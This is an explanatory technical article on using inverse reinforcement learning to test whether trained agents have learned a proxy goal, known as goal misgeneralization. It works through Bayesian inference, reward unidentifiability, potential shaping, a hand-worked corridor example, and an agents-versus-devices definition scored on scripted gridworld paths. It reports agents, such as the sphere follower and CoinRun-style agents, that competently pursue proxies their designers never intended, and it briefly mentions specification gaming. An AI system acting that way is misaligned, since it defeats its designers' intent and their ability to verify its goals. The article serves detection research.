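# Inverse reinforcement learning as a test for goal misgeneralization in trained agents

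## What reward inference is and what goal misgeneralization is

Inverse reinforcement learning is a set of machine learning methods for inferring an agent's goal from a record of its actions. The agent can be a person, an animal or a computer program. Engineers often apply these methods to people. For example, they record how someone drives, estimate the goal behind the driving, and have a machine pursue it.

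Researchers can also apply these methods to trained programs. Reinforcement learning, a common way of training programs to act, strengthens whatever behavior earns a numerical reward. A program that earned high reward in training may still have learned to pursue a different goal that happened to correlate with the reward. If it then competently pursues that goal in new surroundings, researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates goals from behavior, so it is a natural candidate for testing whether this has happened.

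### Reward, policy and return

As an example, a robot moves around a room of nine floor tiles, arranged three by three. It starts on the middle tile of the bottom row. The top right tile has a charger and the top left tile has an open door, and the run ends when the robot reaches either one. Each tile is a *state*. The robot has four *actions* (up, down, left and right), and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state.

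A *reward function* assigns a number to each step. Here it assigns 1 to arriving at the charger and 0 to everything else. Rewards that come later count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the *return* of a run is the discounted total:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, the route up, up, right reaches the charger on the robot's third move and has a return of 0.9² = 0.81. A route with two wasted moves has a return of about 0.66, and leaving by the door has a return of 0. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with high expected return, usually by trial and error. One can write out the best policy for a room this small tile by tile, but the policy for a video game is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell its goal just by reading the network's weights.

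Q(s,a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. On the top middle tile, with the charger to the right and the door to the left, Q is 1 for right, 0.9 for up (bumping into the wall uses up one step), 0.81 for down and 0 for left.

### Inferring a reward from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behavior, whereas reinforcement learning learns a policy from a reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". They identified the central difficulty as the large set of reward functions that make any given policy optimal, including the function that is zero everywhere, under which all policies are equally good. As a heuristic, they proposed choosing a reward function that fits the observed policy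 and most clearly separates it from worse policies. When several reward functions fit the observed behavior equally well, the problem is called *unidentifiability*, and there is more than one type.

Every reward inference method needs behavioral data, a record of which actions the agent took in which states. It also needs a *hypothesis class*, the set of candidate reward functions it can choose from. If the class for the robot contains only "reach the charger" and "reach the door", the method cannot infer "stay off the middle tile", however much data it has. The third requirement is a *behavior model*, an assumption about how an agent with a given reward acts, including how often it errs. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes reward inference as inverting a model of how the demonstrator, the agent that supplied the behavior, plans.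 The output, either a reward function or a probability distribution over reward functions, is called the *inferred reward*.

The simplest behavior model has the agent always take a best action. Real agents slip, so many methods use the Boltzmann model instead:

P(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s,b)), where the sum runs over all actions b.

The number β sets how reliably the agent picks good actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always choosing the best action. When β is above 0, the agent makes small mistakes more often than serious ones. With β = 5, for example, the robot on the top middle tile goes right 50% of the time, up 30%, down 19%, and left, through the door, about 0.3%.

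An *ε-greedy* agent instead takes the best action with probability 1 − ε and draws an action at random from the full set with probability ε, as many reinforcement learning programs do while they explore. With ε = 0.1, the robot goes right 92.5% of the time and takes each other action 2.5% of the time, so it is as likely to walk out of the door as to bump into the wall.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the problem of many fitting rewards into a problem of probabilities. They start from a prior, P(R), which states how plausible each reward function R is before any observation, and update it by Bayes' rule:

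P(R | data) ∝ P(data | R) · P(R)

The behavior model gives P(data | R). Ramachandran and Amir use the Boltzmann model and assume a fixed policy, so the probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of its actions.

Suppose the robot goes up, up, right, and an observer gives "charger" and "door" equal prior probability. The two moves up are equally likely under either goal, so they leave the probabilities at 50–50. For a Boltzmann observer with β = 5, the move right is about 148 times as likely under "charger" as under "door", which raises the probability of "charger" to 99.3%. An observer who assumes an ε-greedy robot with ε = 0.1 gets a ratio of only 37 and a probability of 97.4%. This difference is harmless here, but it would matter more if the robot went through the door by accident while exploring, because the Boltzmann observer would treat that move as much stronger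 evidence for the wrong goal. Ramachandran and Amir explicitly rule out ε-greedy exploration in their assumptions.

They also name an agent trained by reinforcement learning as a possible demonstrator, and they tested one. On randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, they trained a program by Q-learning, a method that estimates Q from experience, and stopped it a little short of the optimal policy. Their reward estimates were closer to the training reward than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm. Reward inference on a trained agent is therefore as old as the Bayesian method. But they scored each estimate by its distance from the training reward and by how well the resulting policy did under that reward, so they assumed that the program had learned to pursue it.

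A second family of methods uses *maximum causal entropy*. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that it models the demonstrator as maximizing return plus a bonus for randomizing between actions. The bonus is the entropy of the action probabilities at each step, which is zero when one action is certain and greatest when all are equally likely. The resulting policy has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann model, but its action values account for the demonstrator's future randomness, whereas the Boltzmann model assumes optimal actions after the current one. In the basic version, the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as "on the charger tile" or "touching a wall". The algorithm computes the policy for the current weights, compares how often that policy and the demonstrator encounter each feature, shifts the weights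 toward features the demonstrator encounters more often, and repeats until the frequencies match. It returns a single reward function rather than a distribution over reward functions, as the Bayesian method does.

In exchange, the entropy methods can handle larger problems than Bayesian inference. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that Bayesian inference had worked only in relatively simple environments, such as small, discrete ones, while researchers had extended the entropy methods to simulated robots with continuous motion. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has since narrowed this gap by introducing a sampling method that handles continuous state spaces.

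### Goal misgeneralization

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world full of obstacles. The agent must visit colored spheres in an order that changes from run to run and that it does not know at the start. It receives positive reward for reaching the correct next sphere and negative reward for reaching a wrong one, and it can observe the reward it has just received. During training, an expert bot is often present and visits the spheres in the correct order. The agent learns to follow the bot, and to remember the order if the bot drops out partway.

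The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it, steering skillfully around the obstacles but collecting one penalty after another, and scored far below a random policy. It could see the penalties and could have explored to find the right order instead. The reward was correct, and the agent never received any for staying close to its partner.

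The *training reward* is the reward function that the designers trained the agent to maximize, here the reward for visiting spheres in the correct order. In all the cases that follow, it is also what the designers intended. A *proxy*, such as a reward for following the partner, is a different reward that favors the same behavior during training but different behavior elsewhere. A *distinguishing environment* is one where the training reward and the proxy favor different actions, and the anti-expert creates one. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the one its designers trained it on.

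The same agent also illustrates a *capability failure*. When Shah and colleagues flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. It scored badly at the intended goal and did not score well at any other. They therefore count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent still has the abilities that the intended goal requires in the new environment and its behavior there fits some other goal. Goal misgeneralization can do more damage than a capability failure. An agent that stands still or wanders at random in the sphere world usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1, while the follower gets a large negative score.

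In goal misgeneralization, the feedback is correct but fits more than one goal. A badly specified reward is a separate problem, called specification gaming. If the designers had rewarded the agent for staying near its partner, following the anti-expert would have been exactly what they rewarded, and the fault would lie in the reward.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, name two necessary conditions for an agent to learn the wrong goal. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and there must be a proxy that correlates with the reward during training but not later. Neither condition determines which goal the agent learns. They expect a proxy to win when it is easier to learn, either because it depends on simpler features or because it gives reward more often. In the sphere world, a partner who is always in view is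 plausibly an easier guide than an order the agent must discover by being penalized for errors.

### What the inference could return

Langosco and colleagues call the reward that an agent appears to be optimizing its *behavioral objective*. They compare the agent's problem to unidentifiability, in which an observer may be unable to tell which of several rewards explains a behavior. Similarly, when the training environment ties the reward to some other feature, the agent's experience does not force it to distinguish the reward from that feature.

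*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) defines a system's behavioral objective as whatever perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. The paper distinguishes this from any objective that the system represents internally and uses to search for actions. Shah and colleagues likewise do not require the agent to represent its goal internally. An inferred reward is therefore a claim about the agent's behavior, and it is only an estimate because no actual method is perfect.

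An actual method run on a trained agent could return the training reward, the proxy or neither. For an agent like the sphere follower, it has detected the problem if it returns the proxy and missed it if it returns the training reward. "Neither" covers a third reward function that matches no goal anyone had in mind, and also a distribution that gives the training reward and the proxy about equal probability. Shah and colleagues did not run reward inference on their agent; they attributed the goal of following to it based on its paths and scores. If reward inference were applied to runs with the expert bot, the prior would strongly influence the answer, because following the partner and visiting the spheres in order predict nearly the same movements. Runs with the anti-expert would distinguish the two goals, provided the hypothesis class contains a reward for following.

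Most applications of inverse reinforcement learning assume that the demonstrator is an expert at the intended task. This is reasonable when a skilled driver demonstrates driving, but it fails here. Assuming it of a trained agent presupposes the answer, since the agent may be an expert at the proxy and very bad at the intended task. An analyst who considers only the training reward has to explain the anti-expert runs as noise by setting β very low. That explanation fits poorly because the Boltzmann model never makes a worse action more likely than a better one, and this agent repeatedly takes the penalized route. Consistent errors in one direction suggest a different reward, but a method can infer that reward only if its hypothesis class includes it.

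The analyst cannot infer both the reward and the behavior model from the data alone. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite impossibility results by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that learning both from a single stream of behavior always admits degenerate solutions when the learner favors simple explanations. The analyst therefore needs information from outside the data, which is easier to get for a trained agent than for a person because the agent's designers know the rules of its environment and the discount factor they trained it with. Skalse and Abate find that even mild errors about either can badly distort the inferred reward. The discount factor remains partly an assumption, however, because an agent that has learned the wrong goal may not weigh the future as its training prescribed.

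To determine which outcome has occurred, one must compare the inferred reward with the training reward and the proxy, but raw numerical differences are a poor guide. Multiplying the robot's reward for reaching the charger by 100 changes the numbers greatly but leaves every optimal policy the same. Moving the original reward of 1 from the charger to the door changes the numbers far less, yet makes the robot leave the room. Skalse and Abate object to measuring errors by ordinary distance between reward functions for this reason.

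Comparing the behavior that two rewards lead to avoids the difficulty, but the result depends on the environment. Gleave and Toyer point out that two rewards can agree on every state in the demonstrations but lead to different actions in states the demonstrator never visited. Skalse and Abate prove that, for optimal, Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy behavior, the remaining ambiguity in an inferred reward is harmless in the environment where it was inferred, but the reward is not guaranteed to transfer to a new one. A training reward and its proxy agree in the training environment by definition, so they should be compared in a distinguishing environment. One can calculate the best policy for each reward exactly in a room of nine tiles, but in a large environment one has to train a new agent on the inferred reward and observe its behavior. That agent may fail to learn the task or learn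 a proxy of its own.

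## A corridor example: when two goals predict the same behavior

An agent's behavior can fit its training reward and a proxy equally well, as a short corridor example shows. The agent and its runs are invented, and the runs are short enough that a reader can do the whole inference by hand. The layout follows CoinRun, a video game in which Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin always at the right end of the level.

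A corridor has seven cells, numbered 1 to 7 from left to right, and a wall at its right end. The agent starts in cell 4 and moves one cell left or right at each step. If it tries to move left from cell 1, it stays there. A run ends when the agent reaches the coin or cell 7. The training reward is 1 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise.

An observer considers two candidate goals, "reach the coin" (the training reward) and "reach the right end" (a proxy). Under each goal, one of the two moves in each cell is better. In the behavior model, the agent takes the better move with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05. This agent is ε-greedy with ε = 0.1, so it chooses at random 10% of the time, and half of those choices are the better move.

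### The coin at the right end

During training the coin is always in cell 7, so both goals prefer a move to the right in every cell. A run with r steps right and l steps left therefore has the same probability under either goal:

0.95^r × 0.05^l

For the direct route of three steps right, this probability is about 0.857 under either goal. For a run with one slip (right, left, right, right, right), it is about 0.041 under either goal. The likelihood ratio between the two goals is therefore exactly 1 in both cases, and Bayes' rule returns the prior. An observer who starts at 50–50 stays there, and one who starts 90% confident in "reach the coin" is still 90% confident after a million runs. That 90% comes entirely from the prior, though it could be mistaken for a finding about the agent.

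According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), if two reward functions lead to the same policy and the same distribution of trajectories, no estimator that uses only this behavior can distinguish them.

### Moving the coin

Now someone puts the coin in cell 2. From cell 4, "reach the coin" prefers left and "reach the right end" still prefers right, so this is a distinguishing environment. Suppose the agent takes three steps right and ends in cell 7. The probability of this run is 0.95³ under "right end" and 0.05³ under "coin", which gives a ratio of

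(0.95/0.05)³ = 19³ = 6,859

in favor of "right end". With equal priors, the probability of "right end" rises to 99.985%. Even an observer who was 99% sure of "coin" beforehand now gives "right end" 98.6%.

Slips along the way do not change this ratio, because each step right multiplies the odds of "right end" by 19 and each step left divides them by 19. Only the net distance matters, so every run that ends in cell 7 favors "right end" by 6,859 to 1, and every run that ends at the coin favors "coin" by 361 to 1. A coin-seeking agent would reach cell 7 by accident in about one run in 6,900.

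The observer can now rule out the training reward but still does not know the agent's goal. Suppose the hypothesis class also contains "touch the end wall". The wall stands beside cell 7 in both versions of the corridor, so this goal and "right end" always predict the same moves. If all three goals start with a probability of one third, "coin" has a probability of 0.007% after the run, and the other two split the rest evenly. With the tall wall at the left end, those two goals would predict different moves. Langosco and colleagues considered the same rival explanation for their CoinRun agent and tested it with further experiments, including one with a permeable wall.

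### A hypothesis class without the agent's goal

Suppose instead that the observer doesn't consider the right end as a possible goal, only "seek the coin" and "avoid the coin". The agent still always heads right. In the training corridor, three steps right lead toward the coin, so they favor "seek" by 6,859 to 1. With the coin in cell 2, the same three steps lead away from it and favor "avoid" by the same ratio. If the observer pools the two runs, the ratios cancel and the posterior returns to 50–50.

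This is the "neither" outcome from the list of possible inference results. More data does not fix the problem, because the result depends on the mix of training runs and runs with the moved coin. Ten direct runs in the training corridor and nine with the moved coin again favor "seek" by 6,859 to 1, although the agent assigns no value to the coin. An observer who saw only training runs would be very confident that the agent had learned its training reward.

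The posterior doesn't show that both candidates fit the data poorly, because Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with one another. Under either candidate, three of the six pooled steps are errors, while the behavior model predicts an average of 0.3 errors in six steps. The probability of the six steps is about 0.0001 under either candidate and 0.735 under "right end". An observer who checks how well the best candidate fits, and not just which one is most probable, would see that the candidate set is missing something.

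Letting the error rate vary makes the problem harder to notice. The error rate that best fits the six steps is 50%, which describes an agent that moves at random. The agent's behavior would then look like a capability failure, even though it walked straight to the end of the corridor both times.

### Representational and experimental unidentifiability

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides unidentifiability into two types. One is *representational unidentifiability*, which means that the same goal can be written as different reward functions. The paper calls two reward functions behaviorally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, regardless of the actions, the transitions between states and the discount factor. For rewards that depend only on the state, it proves that R is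 equivalent to αR + c, for any positive α and any constant c, and to no other reward function. To check whether two reward functions are equivalent, one can subtract each function's lowest value, divide by its range and compare the results. Both (1, 2, 3, 4) and (10, 20, 30, 40) become (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), so they describe the same goal in different units.

Amin and Singh also count constant rewards, such as Ng and Russell's zero reward, as a representational problem, because no experiment can rule them out. They therefore say that an algorithm succeeds if it finds the agent's reward, up to scale and shift, whenever that reward is not constant, no matter what it returns when the reward is constant.

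*Experimental unidentifiability* arises when the observed behavior is optimal under two rewards that are not equivalent. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a maze that always takes a shortest path to a square x. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that another square, y, gives a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever doing so adds no steps. Both explanations fit the agent's behavior in the first maze, but mazes with different walls can distinguish them. Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can choose any environment can remove this type of ambiguity.

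The ties between "coin" and "right end" and between "right end" and "end wall" are both experimental. Moving the coin breaks the first. The tie between "seek" and "avoid" is neither type. Those two goals fit the pooled runs equally badly, and testing in new environments cannot identify the right goal if the class of goals does not contain it.

### Potential shaping

Rewards can also differ in a way that looks much more like a change of goal than a change of units does. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that one can add a certain kind of payment to every step without changing the optimal policy. One chooses any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. For a step from state s to state s′, the new reward is

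R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is *potential shaping*. If runs can end, the potential must be 0 in every terminal state, where a run ends.

In the training corridor, let γ = 0.9. The coin reward is 1 for the step from cell 6 to cell 7 and 0 for every other step. With suitable potentials, the shaped reward is 0.1 for every step right. Cell 7 is terminal, so Φ(7) = 0 and the shaped reward for the last step is 1 + 0 − Φ(6), which equals 0.1 if Φ(6) = 0.9. For the step from cell 5 to cell 6, the shaped reward is 0.9 × 0.9 − Φ(5), which equals 0.1 if Φ(5) = 0.71. The other potentials follow in the same way.

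| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential Φ | 0.122 | 0.247 | 0.385 | 0.539 | 0.710 | 0.900 |
| Coin reward for a step right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shaped reward for a step right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Coin reward for a step left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaped reward for a step left | −0.012 | −0.137 | −0.163 | −0.192 | −0.225 | −0.261 |

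The shaped reward has the same optimal policy as the coin reward, even though it seems to reward moving right, penalize moving left, and ignore the coin. Over a run, each potential that one step adds is subtracted by the next, so the total changes only by −Φ(start). The direct route from cell 4 returns 0.9² = 0.81 under the coin reward and 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 = 0.271 under the shaped reward, a difference of 0.539. Every other run from cell 4 loses the same 0.539, so the ranking of the runs stays the same. The advantage of going right over going left in cell 4 is about 0.154 under both rewards, so a Boltzmann agent would make the wrong move equally often.

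The penalties for stepping left are essential. If a step right earned 0.1 and a step left earned nothing, an agent could pace between cells 4 and 5 forever and collect about 0.53, more than the 0.271 for finishing the run. Under the shaped reward, stepping right from cell 4 and back loses about 0.10.

An analyst who inferred the shaped reward from training runs could not tell from the table whether the agent had learned to seek the coin or to move right, because the table fits both equally well. The two goals lead to different behavior only when the coin moves. If the analyst keeps the formula, with the coin reward now in cell 2 and a potential of 0 there, the best policy is to go to the coin. If the analyst instead keeps the table's numbers as fixed rewards for each cell, the best policy is to go right.

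Potential shaping is a broader family than Amin and Singh's scale and shift. Their definition covers rewards on states and requires the same optimal policies under every discount factor, whereas a shaped reward generally depends on the next state and uses one particular γ. For that γ, shaping preserves the optimal policy under any transitions, so changing the corridor's layout cannot reveal whether a reward has been shaped. In this sense, shaping is also a representational ambiguity. The two families overlap because a potential with the same value k everywhere adds (γ − 1)k to each step, which is a constant shift.

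A constant potential breaks the rule about terminal states, though. In the corridor, adding 1 to every step raises the return of the direct route from 0.81 to 3.52, but an agent that never finishes collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the best policy is to stay away from the coin. Any constant above 1/9 has this effect. Amin and Singh's environments never end, so they do not have this problem. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, likewise notes that constant shifts are harmless only when the length of a run is fixed or otherwise controlled.

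### What each kind of data leaves undetermined

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* catalogs these ambiguities. For each kind of data, the paper gives the set of changes to the reward function that leave the data unchanged. If the set is complete, two reward functions produce the same data exactly when one of these changes turns one into the other. The results hold in the limit of unlimited data, so these ambiguities remain no matter how much data one collects.

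| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| All optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The full policy of a Boltzmann or maximum causal entropy agent | Potential shaping; redistribution among successor states |
| Runs of such an agent | The same two, and any change to unreachable transitions |
| Runs of an optimal agent that uses all its optimal actions | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states it visits |
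| Exact returns of complete runs | Shaping with potential 0 in the starting states; any change to unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states; any change to unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of partial runs | Only changes to impossible transitions |

*Redistribution among successor states* applies when an action can lead to several states. Raising the reward for one outcome and lowering it for another doesn't change the behavior as long as the expected reward stays the same. Redistribution also allows any reward for impossible transitions. An *unreachable* transition is one that no run from the starting states can include.

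The last three rows concern evaluations of behavior, such as a person's judgment about which of two runs is better. These evaluations leave less ambiguity about the goal, but an observer can't get them by watching a trained agent. The third or fourth row describes that observer's situation.

The table shows that an observer can learn more from runs of a Boltzmann agent than from runs of a perfect one, because a Boltzmann agent errs less often when more is at stake. In cell 4 of the training corridor, a Boltzmann agent with β of about 19 steps right 95% of the time. If the coin were worth twice as much, the odds of stepping right would rise from 19 to 1 to 361 to 1, or 99.7% of the time. An observer who knows β can therefore tell a reward of 1 from a reward of 2. An observer who doesn't know β can't, because a larger reward combined with a lower β can produce the same behavior. The corridor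 agent in this example errs 5% of the time whatever is at stake, so an observer can't infer the size of the reward from its errors. But those errors take it into cells that a perfect agent would never visit, where the observer can see which move it prefers.

The third row explains exactly why "coin" and "right end" tie. A full description of the corridor needs the agent's cell and the coin's cell, which makes 49 combinations. Training runs can reach only the seven with the coin in cell 7, and the two rewards agree on all seven. They differ in 12 of the other 42. In six of these, the agent is at a coin outside cell 7, and in the other six, the agent is in cell 7 and the coin is elsewhere. The rewards therefore differ only on transitions that training runs cannot reach, where the data do not constrain them. Putting the coin in cell 2 makes two of the 12 combinations reachable.

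These limits also apply beyond small worlds. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result for maximum-entropy agents to general state and action spaces. With fixed starting conditions and transitions, behavior determines the reward only up to shaping and changes on steps that occur with probability zero. All these theorems assume a correct behavior model. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyzes how much error in that model the inference can tolerate.

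The catalog also helps explain why an inferred reward may not transfer to a new environment. If the reachable states there are very different, the inferred reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's biases. Small changes to the transitions can cause a similar problem. Suppose a new trapdoor sends the agent to cell 1 when it steps right from cell 4. No earlier run includes that transition, so a reward that fits the old runs perfectly could assign it any value. Allowing only rewards that depend on the current state, or on the state and action, removes this freedom, but it does not resolve the tie between "coin" and "right end", because a reward on states can express either goal.

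## A gridworld with known goals

In the corridor example, the posterior measured only how well each candidate goal fit relative to the others, so it could not show that all of them fit badly. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization partly closes this gap by also comparing the candidate goals with explanations in which the policy has no goal. They tried the definition on paths they had scripted through a small grid, so they knew the goal behind each path.

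### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg worked out how to make this comparison in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people predict some systems from their mechanics and others by treating them as if they had beliefs and desires. Newton's laws predict the curved path of a falling stone, whereas "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the curve. A mechanical description of the neural network that picks moves in the go program AlphaGo is mostly a long list of weights, while "it wants to win" is very short. A thermostat is a borderline case because both descriptions are simple.

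In this framework, "agent" has a narrower meaning than usual. An *agent* is a system that an observer describes by the reward it maximizes, and a *device* is one that an observer describes by a fixed rule from inputs to actions. Any system fits either description to some degree, so the observer asks which kind predicts its behavior better. Since the observer knows neither the agent's reward nor the device's rule, each side is a weighted average over many possibilities, called a mixture. In Langosco and colleagues' notation, a trajectory τ has these probabilities:

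p_agt(τ) = Σ p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R), summed over all candidate rewards R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d), summed over all candidate devices d

The weights η are priors, and p_agt(τ | R) is the behavior model. Orseau and colleagues give the two mixtures equal prior probability, so the probability that the system is an agent is

P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

Both mixtures are penalized for their flexibility. In Orseau and colleagues' gridworld, a device reacts only to its last move and the type of cell in front of it. There are 24 such situations with four possible moves in each, which gives 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, deterministic rules. The device mixture gives the first move in any new situation a probability of 1/4. If the system keeps making the same move in that situation, the probability rises to 2/5, then 3/6, and so on. The device mixture therefore predicts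 a path well when the system repeats its moves in the same situations, and poorly when it varies them. The agent mixture starts with its probability spread over possible goals, but once it has a goal that fits, it predicts every turn on the way there.

Both papers report scores as negative logarithms of these probabilities. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, and a score 1 nat lower means a probability about 2.7 times higher. Orseau and colleagues scored a triangle that moved around a grid with four colored balloons as the only candidate goals. A direct trip to one balloon scored 11.3 nats as an agent and 18.2 as a device. A trip that took 66 steps when 36 were enough still scored better as an agent, at 72.0 against 83.5. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall scored 45.6 as an agent and 20.1 as a device.

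### The definition

Langosco and colleagues' definition has two conditions. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization in a new environment if

1. its reward there is low, and
2. p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average over the trajectories it produces there.

A capability failure meets the first condition but not the second. A policy that has learned its training reward robustly meets the second but not the first. To find out which goal the policy pursues, one computes a posterior over behavioral objectives:

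η_agt(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

This method first runs a check that can detect a policy fitting none of the candidate rewards, then applies Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian inference.

The definition does not specify the behavior model. Langosco and colleagues mention the maximum entropy model, which makes a trajectory exponentially more likely the more reward it collects. A more literal option they mention is to define p_agt(τ | R) as the probability that a reinforcement learning algorithm trained on R would produce τ, which they note is intractable to compute. This option could also defeat the purpose of the test. If training on the coin reward reliably produces agents that ignore the coin, this model predicts that behavior under the coin reward, so the inference could return the training reward for an agent that pursues a proxy.

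### Four kinds of scripted path

Laurent Orseau, an author of both papers, ran the experiment on a 20-by-20 grid with four moves. The script fixes a start cell s and a goal cell g. For every run, it also draws a random start and a random goal position. One cell in each run is the true goal, here called the *marked goal*, and the training reward is given for reaching it. The script then produces four types of path.

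| Type | Marked goal | Path |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | At g | Shortest path from a random start to g |
| Goal misgeneralization | In a random cell | Shortest path from a random start to g |
| Capability failure | At g | Random moves from a random start for 50 steps; if the path meets the shortest route from s to g, it follows that route to g |
| Robust | In a random cell | Shortest path from a random start to the marked goal |

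The capability failure is modeled on a policy that has memorized a single route and has not learned how to act elsewhere. The misgeneralizing path is modeled on the maze agents that the same researchers trained, which kept going to the usual corner after the cheese had moved.

The hypothesis class contains one reward for each accessible cell, worth 1 in that cell and 0 elsewhere. The researchers added another candidate by hand, a reward for reaching the marked goal wherever it is. All candidates have equal prior probability. The behavior model is ε-greedy, and the researchers averaged the likelihood over all error rates ε from 0 to 1. Each device takes as input whether the cell ahead is empty, a wall, the start or the goal. The devices also have a uniform prior, and their likelihoods are averaged over ε in the same way.

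Orseau and colleagues derived a formula for this average. In their version of ε-greedy behavior, an error is always a move that is not among the best. If there is one best move at every step and the path takes it in m of its T steps, then

p(τ | R) = (1/3)^(T−m) / ((T + 1) · C(T, m))

where C(T, m) is the number of ways to choose m steps out of T. A path of ten steps straight toward a goal has a likelihood of 1/11 under that goal. With one wrong move, this falls to 1/330. If all ten steps lead away from the goal, it is about 1 in 650,000, so ten steps favor a goal straight ahead over one straight behind by 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1. The corridor observer, who assumed a fixed error rate of 5%, would have found a ratio of 19¹⁰, about 6 trillion to 1. Averaging over ε weakens the evidence because it also considers agents that almost always err, but it spares the analyst from having to guess the error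 rate.

### Scores for agents and devices

The last column of the table converts the published results into odds.

| Type | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | P(agent) | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 | 3.6 million to 1 for agent |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 | 8 million to 1 for agent |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 | 14 to 1 for device |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 | 485 million to 1 for agent |

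For goal misgeneralization, the scores differ by 30 − 14.1 = 15.9 nats, and e^15.9 is about 8 million. The odds for the capability failure are calculated from the published probability because the two scores for that case are rounded too coarsely to use.

The definition therefore separates the two kinds of failure, as Langosco and colleagues intended. But the verdict on the capability failure is much weaker than the others. Guessing each of the 50 moves uniformly among four options gives a log loss of 50 × ln 4 = 69.3 nats, so neither mixture predicted the path much better than guessing. Orseau and colleagues found the same near tie for a triangle that moved at random for 100 steps, with a probability of 92% for "device". Both mixtures can imitate random behavior when ε is high, and the framework has no category for a system that is neither an agent nor a device.

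The agent scores cannot distinguish the misgeneralizing policy from the robust one, since both are assigned a probability above 99.99% of being agents. Only the reward in the new environment separates them, and a low reward does not show which other goal the policy pursues. The posterior over goals would show this, but the published table omits it. Computing the agent score already required part of a reward inference, because the score sums over every candidate goal, but only the sum was reported.

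### The posterior over goals

The formulas are simple enough to estimate the posterior for an example. Take an open 20 by 20 grid and a path that runs ten cells to the right and stops in column 13. Moving right is the only best move toward the cell where the path ends and toward the seven cells beyond it in the same row. The likelihood covers only the moves, not the decision to stop, so these eight cells tie at about 12% each. If the goal is in another row, in column 13 or beyond, every step right is still a best move, but a vertical move would be equally good. Each step then contributes a factor of ½, which makes each of these goals about a thousand times less likely than each of those eight.

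A second path that climbs ten cells up column 13 and stops in the same cell reduces the likelihood of the cells farther right by a factor of about a thousand, because a policy heading there could equally well have moved right. The original path reduces the likelihood of the cells farther up by the same factor. If the shared end cell is in row 12, its probability of being the goal is now about 98.5%. The inference therefore needs paths that converge from several starting points, because a single path shows only the direction of the goal. Orseau and colleagues' triangle illustrates the same limit. When it changed targets partway, the posterior could not concentrate on the green balloon until the triangle had entered a corridor leading there.

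With enough starting points, the three purposeful types of path would give different posteriors:

- For the in-distribution paths, "cell g" and "the marked goal" tie at 50–50 however many runs there are, because the marked goal is always in cell g. This is the corridor's tie between "coin" and "right end" again. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls such a level *proxy non-distinguishing*. Every policy that is optimal for the proxy there is also optimal for the training reward, so training never discourages the proxy.
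- For the misgeneralizing paths, the posterior concentrates on "cell g", which is the proxy. A single run can be enough to make "the marked goal" very unlikely, if the marked goal lies in a clearly different direction.
- For the robust paths, it concentrates on "the marked goal", which is the training reward. This takes at least two runs with the marked goal in different places. In any one run, the marked goal occupies some particular cell, and a fixed preference for that cell predicts the same moves.

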